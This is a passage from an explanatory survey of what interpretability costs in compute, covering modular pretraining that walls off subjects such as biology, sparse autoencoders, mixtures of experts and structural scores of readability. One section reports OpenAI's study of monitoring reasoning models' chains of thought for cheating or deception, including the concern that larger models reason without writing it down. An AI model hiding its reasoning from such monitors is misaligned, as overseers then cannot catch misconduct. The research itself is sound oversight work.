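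Some biology inevitably remains in the unlabelled text, such as in an article about a chemist. A test with a smaller model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish suggests that most of this knowledge still ends up in the reserved weights. The researchers reserved weights for Spanish but left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they removed the Spanish weights, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on about 965,000 Spanish tokens. Even without masking, Spanish text mostly changed the Spanish weights, apparently because those weights had already specialised.

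### The compute penalty for separating biology

To convert losses into compute, Shilov and colleagues trained four baselines with 34 to 254 million weights, each on about 20 tokens per weight. For each of three groups of subjects, they fitted a power law without a floor to the baselines' losses. They used these curves to estimate how much compute a baseline would need to match the masked model's final loss. Their penalty is the percentage by which this estimate is lower than the compute used to train the masked model, so a penalty of 50% means k = 2.

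The table gives their results, with k in brackets. It includes two models trained on filtered text. One was trained without the biology articles, and the other without those articles or any on medicine, chemistry and the environment, labelled "related subjects" in the table.

| Model | General subjects | Related subjects | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked, biology weights removed | 5% (1.05) | 38% (1.6) | 99% (100) |
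| Biology articles filtered out | −10% (0.91) | 7% (1.1) | 95–96% (20–25) |
| Related articles filtered out too | −15% (0.87) | 67% (3.0) | 95–96% (20–25) |

The aim here is a high penalty on biology, and the penalties on the other subjects are unwanted side effects. The 99% figure is slightly extrapolated because the smallest baseline used about 1.8% of the largest one's compute.

The paper gives the penalty on general subjects as 5% where it reports the measurement, but 6% in its introduction and a closing remark. The 5% figure is better, although k is close to 1.05 either way. The two numbers may describe the same result, since if the baseline needs 5.4% less compute than the masked model, the masked model needs 5.7% more than the baseline. Some penalty is expected, because the general weights learn nothing from the 3.7% of the text labelled as biology.

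Filtering has a negative penalty on general subjects because the filtered models trained for as many steps as the baseline, with more text on those subjects replacing the deleted articles. This gain comes from the choice of text, so it is not evidence about the efficiency of a modular design. It is also surprisingly large, since deleting 3.7% of the text makes room for only about 4% more of everything else. Either the deletion also freed capacity in a small model, or the conversion from loss to compute is off by several percentage points. If the conversion is off, the 5% figure for masking is equally uncertain.

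#### What it costs to keep the biology

A developer might want to give trusted users a version with the biology weights still in place. With full masking, that version had a penalty of 85% on biology (a k of about 6.7), which means that an ordinary model could have learned as much biology with 15% of the compute. The penalty was probably so high because labelled biology text could change only a small part of each layer.

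Shilov and colleagues also tried a looser version, in which biology text could change the vocabulary weights and the weights that carry the feedforward neurons' output to later layers. The penalty on biology fell to 30% (a k of 1.4), and performance on general subjects was about 1% better than the baseline's in compute terms. However, the separation was weaker, because removing the biology weights gave a penalty on biology of only 88%, a k of about 8 instead of 100. This version also had four times as many biology neurons, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from looser masking.

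The compute penalty also depends on how the masking works. The original form of gradient routing stopped the error signal from passing back through the masked neurons, which also disturbed learning in the other weights. On the same Wikipedia task, a model trained this way finished with roughly the loss that the model trained without biology articles had reached after 20% of its training, a fivefold difference in compute.

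### How the cost depends on the strictness of the separation

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) introduced a successor called GRAM. For each subject to be separated, GRAM adds a small module of extra neurons to every feedforward layer. Training on text about a subject always updates that subject's module but only sometimes updates the shared weights. On general text, training occasionally switches on a random module so that the shared weights work well with or without it.

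The researchers report the fraction of the baseline's training steps that it needed to reach the modular model's loss. This compute ratio is roughly 1/k. In one experiment, they trained models with 26 million weights on children's stories, separated four of 48 topics, and varied how often stories on those topics updated the shared weights. The table converts their ratios to k.

| How often the shared weights learn from separated topics | k on other topics | k on separated topics, module on | k on separated topics, module off |
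|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.11 | 1.14 | 1.45 |
| 30% of the time | 1.07 | 1.05 | 1.31 |
| Always | 1.03 | 0.96 | 1.12 |

Stricter separation makes removal more complete but reduces performance more in other areas. With the module off, k is far lower for alien stories than for biology because alien stories use mostly the same language as other children's stories.

Roland and colleagues then trained on web text, code and scientific papers, with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. In a test at 200 million weights, k on general text was 1.06 when each training step used a single kind of text, and 1.01 when each step mixed several kinds. Most of the excess over 1 in the first result came from the training code, because an ordinary model trained the same way had a k of 1.05. Compared with a baseline trained with the same code, the modules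 added about 1% in both cases. The test used one run per method, so a difference this small could be noise.

On the separated subjects, the mixed version had a k of 0.90 with the right module on, so it learned them more efficiently than the baseline. The extra neurons may explain this, although the researchers shortened the modular model's training to offset the operations those neurons add.

Performance on general text also stayed close to the baseline's in models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, although the researchers trained only one model per method at the two largest sizes. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, has not tested the method at the scale of its leading models. It warns that some dangerous knowledge may be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate.

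### A penalty that grows on the removed subject

The same unit also describes the effects of deleting text, which needs no modules. Rathi and Radford got their k of about 7,000 on medical text by deleting individual tokens. When they deleted whole documents instead, k was about 30 for a model of the same size, close to the 20 to 25 that Shilov and colleagues found for deleting biology articles. Multipliers are clearer than percentages for large penalties, because 7,000 and 30 become 99.99% and 97%, which look almost the same.

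Both kinds of deletion had a larger k in larger models. Rathi and Radford interpret this as a smaller scaling exponent on medical text. Roland and colleagues found the same trend when they kept virology and removed cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, whether they filtered the text or switched off the modules for those subjects. They suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can pick up from any text, while larger models go on to learn the facts of a subject. A model that never trained on the subject can't learn those facts, so it still improves with size but falls further behind a baseline of the same size.

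This growth helps when the aim is to remove a subject, but it would be a serious problem in an interpretable design, because k on the affected material could be modest in a small trial and very large in a full-sized model.

### Knowing where a function sits and reading how it works

Modularity could help people understand a model by showing where a function is located, so that they can switch it off or check whether it contributed to an answer. It could also make it easier to see how the function works.

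Selective gradient masking provides the first benefit. Without the biology weights, the Wikipedia model needed 350 steps of further training on data that was half biology to match the baseline's performance on biology. The model trained without biology or related articles also needed 350 steps, while a model trained normally and then modified to suppress its biology knowledge needed only 50. The reserved weights therefore held all or nearly all of the Wikipedia model's biology knowledge.

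The method does nothing to provide the second benefit. Roland and colleagues state that GRAM places no constraints on how a module represents what it learns. A neuron in a biology module could respond to photosynthesis, bird migration and blood types. Fitting a whole subject into 64 neurons per layer might increase superposition, since many features would have to share each neuron.

#### Experts that no subject owns

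Mixtures of experts are also modular in form, and developers adopt them because they save compute. But the division into experts does not show where knowledge of a subject is stored. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) sorted exam questions into nine fields, such as physics and law, and listed the experts that three models used most in each field. The overlap between two fields, measured as the number of experts on both lists divided by the number on either list, averaged about 0.87 in all three models. In OLMoE, which uses eight of its 64 experts at a time in each layer, two fields typically shared at least seven of their eight most-used experts.

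Wang and colleagues call this shared group a "standing committee" and suggest that it handles syntax and the structure of reasoning, while less-used experts supply specialist knowledge. Their method may exaggerate the overlap because, by default, they recorded the router's choice at the last token of each question, where exam questions on different subjects are probably similar.

*The Expert Strikes Back* offers the best evidence that experts are easier to interpret than ordinary layers. It compared 12 models by training classifiers to detect 58 concepts from the output of one or a few neurons. Classifiers using a single neuron did better on mixtures of experts than on dense models, especially when the router used a smaller share of the experts. OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion weights per token, beat a 7-billion-weight dense model from the same family.

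However, the test gave mixtures some advantages. For each concept, it used the best expert in the best layer, which gave a mixture many more chances to succeed. It also evaluated each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it. If most of those tokens already express the concept, a neuron can score well even if it barely distinguishes them from the rest.

In the same study, a language model described what each expert does. One expert in OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX, a system for typesetting mathematics, and another continues the text of patents. Most experts seem to perform narrow tasks like closing brackets, which fits the finding that whole subjects do not have their own experts. A second language model used each description to pick out the expert's 10 texts from a set of 20, with the rest coming from other experts. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 on F1, a measure that accounts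 for both missed texts and wrong picks, compared with 0.67 for picking all 20 texts.

To test whether the descriptions predict an expert's effect on the output, the researchers wrote prompts for 30 OLMoE experts, each with a word that the expert should promote. In most cases, the expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to that word. Only eight experts in a layer are active at a time, so this shows little more than that the router selected the right expert. That is still informative, because the router left these experts out in 80% of cases when the prompts were written for other experts.

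These descriptions cover when the model uses an expert and which words the expert makes more likely. Unlike the circuits in sparse models, they don't explain how the neurons inside the expert produce that result. A mixture of experts can therefore have a k below 1 and somewhat clearer neurons than a dense model, while most of its workings remain unexplained.

### Training for modularity to aid interpretation

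Other researchers have trained networks to be modular specifically so that people could understand them. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) encourages small networks to divide into groups of neurons, with strong connections within each group and weak ones between them. It reports "little loss in accuracy", but converting that loss to k requires a curve that relates accuracy to compute. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) applies a similar method to networks that learn to act by trial and error. It penalises long connections between neurons, an idea borrowed from the brain, then searches the trained network for modules and tries to establish what each one does.

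How a language model is trained may affect the readability of its modules more than a design meant to make them readable. *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) gave each expert an anchor, a list of numbers that the router compares with each token. In a model with 559 million weights, some experts specialised in recognisable categories, such as possessive pronouns. The paper attributes this specialisation to the training recipe, not the anchors. With either type of router, the words each expert handled were more closely related if the model began training with one expert per token, rather than two, before moving to four.

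Modularity can also make circuits smaller without giving each module a clearer function. Roland and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Golechha and colleagues trained networks to form clusters with little interaction between them. The circuits became smaller, but the clusters were no more specialised in particular tasks. Such a network would be more interpretable than its baseline if measured by the edge counts used for sparse models, although a person still couldn't say what each cluster was for.

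## Costs measured on models that are already trained

Researchers can also estimate how much compute readability requires without training a constrained model at full size. They can replace part of a trained model with a more readable substitute and convert the resulting drop in performance into an equivalent amount of training compute. They can also make a model's written reasoning easier to follow and count the extra inference compute, the compute used each time the model runs. Both methods give results in units of compute, like the penalty k, but neither measures the compute needed to build a model that is interpretable by design.

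### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train on the internal numbers of a finished model. It converts the list of numbers x at one point in the model into a much longer list z, in which almost every entry is zero, and then reconstructs x from z. Researchers call each entry of z a latent. If superposition has packed many features into x, they hope each latent will pick out one of them.

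Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used a version in which the researcher chooses how many latents can be active:

z = the m largest entries of W(x − b), with all others set to zero

x̂ = Vz + b

Here W and V are weights, b is a learned offset and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training minimises the squared difference between x̂ and x. (Leo Gao also led OpenAI's later work on weight-sparse transformers.)

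The team trained its largest autoencoder, which had 16 million latents, on GPT-4's activations from a layer five sixths of the way through the model, using 40 billion tokens of text. To measure how much information the autoencoder missed, they ran GPT-4 with the reconstructed activations x̂ in place of the originals x at that layer, changing nothing else. The loss rises more when the missing information matters more for prediction.

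#### Converting the damage into pretraining compute

Earlier papers compared this rise in loss with the rise from setting x to zero. On that scale, 100% means no damage and 0% means the substitute is as bad as zeros. Setting x to zero does so much damage that even a poor substitute scores well. The GPT-4 autoencoder scored 98.2%. If the original loss were 2.0 and zeros raised it to 12.0, that score would correspond to a loss of 2.18, and an increase of 0.18 is substantial for a large language model.

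Gao and colleagues instead calculated how much pretraining compute a language model would need to reach the same loss as GPT-4 with the autoencoder inserted. They found that it would need 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4, so k is 10.

This figure covers a substitute at a single layer. The other layers ran as usual and are no easier to interpret than before. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), a summary for general readers, also reports that many latents were hard to interpret. It estimates that a full map of a leading model's concepts might take billions or trillions of latents.

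The loss in capability also depends on the size of the model. When Gao and colleagues held the number of active latents fixed, larger models in the GPT-4 family needed larger autoencoders to reach the same reconstruction error. An autoencoder of fixed size would therefore probably reconstruct a larger model's activations less accurately.

A bigger autoencoder reduces the loss of capability, but a small loss doesn't guarantee readability. Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an autoencoder has unlimited latents and activates only one at a time (k = 1). It could assign a separate latent to every possible state of the model and reconstruct each state perfectly, but it would be an endless list of states with no structure for anyone to understand.

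### How much the price depends on the substitute

Later papers on substitutes mostly report the rise in loss itself, and several have found ways to reduce it that take little compute. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) left the autoencoder fixed and made small trainable adjustments to the language model around it, which closed 30% to 55% of the gap in loss. If loss falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, an improvement of that size would reduce a k of 10 to between 2.8 and 5. The experiments used much smaller models than GPT-4, so this is only an illustration.

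Karvonen (2025) found in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* that a short final round of training aimed at the model's predictions, rather than at reconstructing x, also lowered the loss substantially. Several forms of this fine-tuning gave similar gains that were not additive when combined, which suggests that they all corrected the same simple error. Some scores on other tests of autoencoder quality improved, while others got worse. The penalty in training compute can therefore fall without the latents becoming more useful to a person.

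A comparison with ordinary neurons supports the same conclusion. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the output of a whole feedforward step from the step's input. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) tested transcoders against a simpler substitute, made by pruning most of the model's own neurons. On Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, the pruned neurons at first had a higher reconstruction error than a constant guess. Training a single linear map on their output then brought the model's predictions closer to the original's than transcoders did, even though the reconstruction was still much worse. Some of what a transcoder captures therefore has little effect on what the model predicts.

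Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split up the model's weights rather than its activations. They write each weight matrix as a sum of many simple matrices and train these so that only a few are needed for any given input. During training, they also search for the combinations of supposedly unnecessary matrices whose removal does the most damage, then adjust the matrices so that removing them does less damage.

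On a language model with 67 million weights, the method gave a better trade-off than transcoders between using few parts and reconstructing accurately. The parts, together with a correction for whatever they miss, add up to the original weights, so the model performs as before when all of them are switched on. A readable account of any one prediction uses only a few parts, so the relevant measure is how much the loss rises when the rest are switched off.

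### Bridges between dense and sparse models

A substitute can also be a whole model. In their study of weight-sparse transformers, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model to match an already trained dense model step by step. They connected the two with a bridge before each attention and feedforward step. Each bridge has an encoder that converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder that converts them back. The bridge is in effect a sparse autoencoder whose latents are the activations of a working model, so a researcher can follow how one latent affects the next.

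Training uses hybrid runs to keep the translation accurate. In each run, either the dense or the sparse model processes the text up to a certain step, and the other takes over. Training pushes the hybrid's predictions towards those of the dense model. A four-layer model has eight steps, so there are 2^8, or 256, possible mixtures of dense and sparse steps, but the team trained only on hybrids that switch once.

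They then tested whether a change they understood in the sparse model would have the expected effect in the dense one. One channel in the sparse model recorded whether a string had opened with a single or double quotation mark. They gave the models a string with a double mark, changed the channel to its value for a single mark, and translated this change through the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A second test used a channel that was strongly negative on lines of code that should end in a colon. Changing it made the dense model more likely to write a colon after "return True", where none belongs, but the effect was weaker.

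These results are preliminary. They come from two channels that the researchers chose by hand in four-layer models. They also don't include a compute figure, because the team measured changes in particular answers. The team could have converted the loss of a hybrid into compute but didn't.

Bridges still require training a sparse model, which takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as training a comparable dense model. Gao and colleagues suggest reducing that compute by explaining only part of the dense model's behavior. For example, a developer could train a bridged sparse model only on text that involves deception or refusals.

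### Which weights in a substitute matter

Anthropic researchers have examined how much of a substitute contributes to good predictions. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights and replaced its feedforward step with a transcoder. They then calculated the direct effect of every readable unit on every other, such as the effect of an input token on the score of an output token. There were about 331 million of these effects, which they call virtual weights.

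Many virtual weights are by-products of superposition. The original model has to pass all its information through only 256 numbers, so unrelated units end up connected. For example, the largest virtual weight from the token "IN" to an output token favours "utions" as the next token, though "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. Someone interpreting the model by its largest weights would mistake this connection for something the model had learned.

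The researchers scored each weight's effectiveness and helpfulness. Effectiveness estimates how much the model's predictions would change without the weight, and helpfulness is how much the loss would rise, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. The weight from "IN" to "utions" was harmful, but only about a thousandth as effective as the strongest weights from "IN". In general, the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, the helpful ones' total effect on loss was about 13 times that of the harmful ones.

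The researchers then removed weights, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss.

| Virtual weights removed | Virtual weights left | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.01 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.07 |

The model's loss was 3.38 before pruning. At a scaling exponent of 0.05, the last two rises in loss would correspond to a k of about 1.06 and 1.5, although the right exponent for such a small model is unknown. When the researchers kept only 1% of the model's weights, about as many as the original transformer had, it performed much worse.

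The small capability losses come with a very large explanation. Even after Turner and colleagues removed 85% of the virtual weights, the substitute model had 17 times as many weights as the model it was supposed to explain. Nearly half of the sampled weights helped at least slightly on average, so ranking them better probably wouldn't shrink the explanation much. Turner and colleagues think progress depends on finding better units than tokens and transcoder features. They also estimate, more hopefully, that 2.4% of the weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness, but removing many weights at once could do more damage than the individual scores imply.

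The increases in loss also exclude the transcoder's error, so they measure only the effect of pruning. The transcoder's output differs from that of the real feedforward step, and the researchers add the difference back as a correction, much like the remainder in Steerling-8B's concept layer.

### Why a substitute's price is not the cost of an interpretable design

When a developer trains a sparse model or a concept model, the product itself loses capability. A substitute leaves the original model unchanged, so OpenAI could keep serving GPT-4 at full strength and use the autoencoder only to study it. The k of 10 describes how much of GPT-4's performance the explanation fails to account for. If a dangerous ability depends on the part that the latents miss, someone who reads only the latents won't see it.

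The loss measured by substituting a sparse layer into a trained model could be larger or smaller than the loss from designing a model to be interpretable. A model trained with a sparse layer from the start could learn to work with it, and the experiments that adjusted a model around a fixed autoencoder suggest that this would recover much of the loss. But a fully readable model would need such a layer at every step, and the GPT-4 figure covers only one. The substitution experiments do not show which effect is larger.

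The two kinds of compute penalty would be the same only if a developer deployed the substitute itself. A company that replaced GPT-4 with its autoencoder version would have used all of GPT-4's pretraining compute, plus the compute to train the autoencoder, to get a model that performs like one pretrained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

### Paying for legibility every time a model runs

A developer can also make up for lost performance after training by letting the model use more compute on each task. Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* measures lost performance this way. If an aligned model needs T% more inference compute to match its unaligned counterpart on some capability, the alignment tax is T%. The definition works equally well for a constraint that makes a model easier to interpret.

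Leike's examples use best-of-n sampling, in which the model produces n answers and a selection step keeps the best. If the aligned model always needs two answers to match the unaligned model's one, the tax is 100%. If it needs four answers on 10% of tasks and one on the rest, Leike puts the tax at 40%, but a reader pointed out that it should be 30%. The average number of answers per task is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3, compared with 1 for the unaligned model. Leike's figure includes the one answer that the model would have produced anyway. In general, needing n answers on a fraction f of tasks gives a tax of f(n − 1).

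Extra answers make up for lost capability better on some tasks than on others. Suppose the baseline solves 75% of a set of problems and the constrained model has a 50% chance of solving each one. If its attempts are independent and a checker always recognises a correct answer, two attempts succeed 75% of the time, which is a tax of 100%. But if the constrained model can never solve some of the problems that the baseline solves, no amount of sampling will close the gap, and T has no finite value. Without a reliable way to pick the best answer, the tax is higher or the method fails.

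#### OpenAI's monitorability tax

Reasoning models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before giving a final answer. A second model can monitor this text for signs of cheating or deception. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict properties of a model's behaviour, such as whether it relied on a hint. OpenAI tested monitorability in 24 environments.

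OpenAI studied how monitorability depends on model size by training a family of models whose pretraining compute varied about 100-fold. It then trained each model by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. It ran every model at several levels of reasoning effort, which control how long a model reasons, and compared the monitorability of models that scored equally well on standard tests.

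A small model that reasoned for longer could match a larger model run at low reasoning effort, and the small model's reasoning was easier to monitor. OpenAI had expected that a larger model might be harder to monitor, because it does more computation per token and can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. But the small model has to produce many more tokens, and OpenAI calls the extra inference compute a "monitorability tax".

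OpenAI also uses the term for a loss of capability. A developer with compute to spare could use it to make the large model think for longer instead of switching to the small one. The large model would then score slightly higher but be harder to monitor, and the tax in this second sense is the difference in score between the two models at equal compute.

The evidence is limited. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one was well off the trend in monitorability. The capability tests resembled the training tasks, so the trade-off may differ on unfamiliar tasks. The comparison also doesn't account for waiting time, which could make a slow model unsuitable for some products.

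Developers can limit some of the extra compute to answers that need a closer look. OpenAI found that asking a model a follow-up question, such as whether it had done anything "sketchy", made its behaviour easier to monitor, especially if its original reasoning was brief. The improvement was smaller when the monitor could see the reply but not the new chain of thought. A developer who asked follow-up questions about 5% of answers would use 5% more compute if each follow-up took as much as the original answer.

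This tradeoff is for legible text, not legible weights. The small model is an ordinary model, not designed to have more readable internals than the large one. OpenAI presents monitoring as a complement to research on model internals.

### Combining training costs with running costs

A developer trains a model once but runs inference every time someone uses it, so a training penalty of 2 and an inference tax of 50% cannot be added together. Their combined effect depends on how much text the model will process over its lifetime.

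Training a dense baseline with N weights on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOPs, and processing U tokens in use takes about 2NU. With a training penalty k and an inference tax t, written as a fraction, the total relative to the baseline is

(3kD + (1 + t)U) / (3D + U)

Compared with a baseline trained on 1 trillion tokens, one hypothetical interpretable design needs twice the training compute and the same compute to run. Another needs the same training compute but 50% more compute to run.

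| Tokens processed in use | Total compute if training doubles | Total compute if inference rises by 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 1.75 times the baseline | 1.13 times |
| 6 trillion | 1.33 times | 1.33 times |
| 100 trillion | 1.03 times | 1.49 times |

The design with the higher training cost is much more expensive for a research model that few people use. For a popular product, inference makes up nearly the whole bill, so the extra training cost adds little to the total and the other design's inference tax applies to almost all of it. The two designs cost the same at 6 trillion tokens processed in use, so a developer has to forecast usage to tell which is cheaper.

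A training penalty can also bring an inference tax, depending on how the constrained model catches up. If it trains on four times as much text, k is 4 and the compute needed to run it stays the same per token. If it has twice as many weights and trains on twice as much text, k is also 4, but each token takes twice as much compute to run. Weight-sparse transformers need more compute for both training and inference, so their proportional compute penalty would not shrink with heavy use.

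OpenAI's small reasoning model, by contrast, takes less compute to train than the large model but more to run for the same performance. If usage is low, a developer who has trained neither could use less compute overall by choosing the small model, which is easier to monitor. A developer who has both has already spent the training compute, so only the compute for running them still matters.

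## Scores based on a model's internal structure

A developer can often lower a model's compute penalty, k, by accepting a less interpretable model. Comparing designs therefore requires both k and an interpretability score for each model.

Most interpretability scores rank models without showing how far apart they are. The table shows three invented models scored by average circuit size (lower is better) and by the share of weights that follow a short rule (higher is better).

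| Model | Compute penalty k | Average circuit size (edges) | Weights that follow a short rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4,000 | 12% |
| B | 4 | 1,000 | 6% |
| C | 8 | 500 | 15% |

If readability is measured by circuit size, it improves with each increase in k, so a developer might reasonably choose any of the three. If it is measured instead by the share of weights that follow a rule, B is less readable than A and needs more compute, so there is no reason to choose B.

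The two scores can show that one design beats another on both axes, but not how much capability is given up for each unit of interpretability. Going from A to B doubles k and removes 3,000 edges, which halves the circuit size twice. Going from B to C doubles k again but removes only 500 edges, which halves the circuit size once. The second doubling of k therefore achieves a sixth as much as the first when measured in edges removed, but half as much when measured in halvings. Nobody has shown which measure, if either, matches the improvement in a person's understanding.

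Scores measured on real models can also conflict. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether the nodes in their sparse models' circuits work as on/off switches by allowing each node only two values and measuring how much worse the circuit performed. If the circuit still works, a reader needs to know only when each node is on, not how strongly. Setting more weights to zero in a model of fixed size made circuits smaller but generally made the nodes less like switches, though the results were noisy. A node can also be understandable without being a switch. For example, one node had three meaningful values: outside a list, inside a list, and inside a nested list.

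A score must also be computable for the baseline model, which rules out Guide Labs' concept measures. Structural scores meet this requirement because every network has weights and connections to count.

### Circuit size

Circuit size leaves out what the parts mean, and it depends on whether the researcher counts nodes, edges or something else.

*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) removed 70% or 90% of the weights from a trained image classifier, then trained it further to recover accuracy. For each of 100 classes, such as American alligator, Zhang searched for a small set of nodes that could reproduce the model's decisions about whether an image belonged to the class. The table also gives a modularity score, which measures how cleanly the weights divide into groups.

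| Weights removed | Modularity (higher is more modular) | Weights in circuits, relative to the original | Share of all nodes in a circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 1 | 15.0% |
| 70% | 0.54 | about 1/3 | 15.8% |
| 90% | 1.03 | about 1/9 | 15.8% |

The pruned models look much simpler by the first two scores and slightly more complex by the third. Their circuits have fewer weights only because pruning removed weights throughout the models. A person would still have to understand about 11,700 nodes per circuit.

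This result is compatible with OpenAI's, because Zhang pruned a finished model while OpenAI trained with sparse weights from early on. Zhang suggests that training can reorganise a model's computation to suit sparse weights, whereas pruning leaves the old organisation in place. Nobody has yet tested this by training the same image classifier with sparse weights from the start.

Circuit size also depends on the search method. When Zhang ran the search on all the images of one class first instead of shuffling them, the gap between the 90%-pruned model and the original grew from 1.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits traced through neurons in ordinary language models need no more parts than circuits traced through sparse autoencoder features. A better search method could therefore make a dense baseline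 model look more readable without changing the model.

Even a very small network can be hard to understand. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has published a set of models with 8 to 1,408 weights. ARC's *AlgZoo* presents them as challenging test cases for understanding networks completely.

### Sparsity and description length

Sparsity is the share of weights or activations that are zero. It is easy to calculate, but the designer of a weight-sparse model sets it directly, so it measures the constraint rather than the constraint's effect on readability. It also does not describe what the remaining weights do.

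Description length counts the bits needed to communicate an explanation. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, applied it to sparse autoencoders. If m of an autoencoder's D latents are active on a token, describing them takes up to about

m · (B + log₂ D) bits

where B is the number of bits used for each latent's strength and log₂ D is the number needed to identify it. For an autoencoder on the language model GPT-2 with 65 of 25,000 latents active and B = 7, this comes to 1,405 bits per token. Sending GPT-2's 768 activations directly, at the same precision, takes 5,376.

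The sparsest code has a separate latent for every possible text, and identifying the one active latent takes about 2,000 bits for texts of 128 tokens. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits, apparently because they multiplied B by log₂ D instead of adding them. The formula also leaves out the list of latents. The comparison somewhat favours the ordinary autoencoder, because the autoencoder's code captures only 93% of the variation in the activations, while the other two codes are exact.

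The sparser of two autoencoders can have the longer description even in much smaller examples. Suppose two features each appear in 10% of inputs, independently. An autoencoder could have one latent for each feature, or three latents for "only the first", "only the second" and "both". The three-latent version is sparser, with an average of 0.19 active latents instead of 0.20, but its description is longer, at 0.954 bits per input instead of 0.938.

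Ayonrinde and colleagues also compared autoencoders that reconstructed images of handwritten digits with equal error. The least sparse learned small fragments, and the sparsest learned nearly whole digits. The one with the shortest description learned pen strokes, which many digits share.

A short description can still be unreadable, as a compressed computer file is. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore also require that a reader can understand each feature separately, without checking how it interacts with the others. With 25,000 latents, checking those interactions would mean examining about 312 million pairs. The bit count does not measure whether an explanation meets this requirement.

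For sparse models, the result depends on whether the description covers one task or the whole network. Listing the positions of one million nonzero weights takes about 4.7 million bits in a network of 10 million weights and 11.4 million bits in a network of a billion. The larger network therefore has a longer overall description, although OpenAI found that widening a network while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed makes the circuits for individual tasks smaller.

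### Proof length

A proof about a model's performance can also test how well someone understands the model. Running the model on every possible input proves how accurate it is without any understanding of how it works, but someone who understands it should be able to prove nearly the same result with much less calculation.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 tiny transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models attend much more to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to. The table shows three of the 102 kinds of proof the researchers tried and measures their length in arithmetic operations.

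| What the proof uses | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 million inputs, with no explanation | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| The separate paths through the model | 34 million | 95.3% |
| The full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

A proof must assume the worst case for anything its explanation leaves out, so a wrong explanation cannot score well, though it can when the score is circuit size. Gross and colleagues found that among proofs of similar length, those based on a more faithful simplification tended to guarantee a higher accuracy.

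The same strictness makes the method hard to extend. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices separately, the real errors stayed small, but the worst-case errors multiplied until the proof guaranteed almost nothing. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice. Their models also had only one attention layer and no feedforward neurons.

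ARC supported this work, and its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes a less strict alternative. Surprise accounting, as the method is called, adds the information in an explanation to the information needed for whatever the explanation fails to predict. A short explanation that misses a lot can therefore score worse than a longer one that misses little.

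### Whether small circuits are faithful

The evidence that sparse training makes models readable rests largely on small circuits, which researchers find by optimisation. Earlier experiments showed that such a search can get useful performance even from untrained networks. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019), networks with random weights recognised 80% of handwritten digits after researchers masked (switched off) selected weights and left the rest unchanged. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, they reached 24%, compared with 10% for guessing. A better search raised that to 65.4%, and *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) reports a masked random network that matched an ordinary dense one. *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?* (2021) extended the method to translation.

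The weights in these networks were untrained, so the ability came from the choice of which ones to remove. A search for circuits also removes parts of a network to reduce its error on a task, so it might create a circuit that the full model never uses.

Jacob Drori found signs of this in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, his replication of OpenAI's experiments with two-layer models trained on simple stories. He ran four tests:

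- **A nonsense task.** Drori searched for a circuit that continues a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10.
- **Missing attention.** In the full model, an attention head picks out the name in the sentence. In the "he" or "she" circuit, the same head attends equally to every token and works only because the remaining nodes barely respond to anything but names.
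- **Changed roles.** One node separated questions from statements in the circuit but not in the full model.
- **New inputs.** The model had to complete sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The search used only sentences with one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by matching the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second. On sentences with two names of the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, so it must mostly have matched the first name. Drori ran the search 100 times, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of those circuits used the wrong rule and almost always failed on the new sentences.

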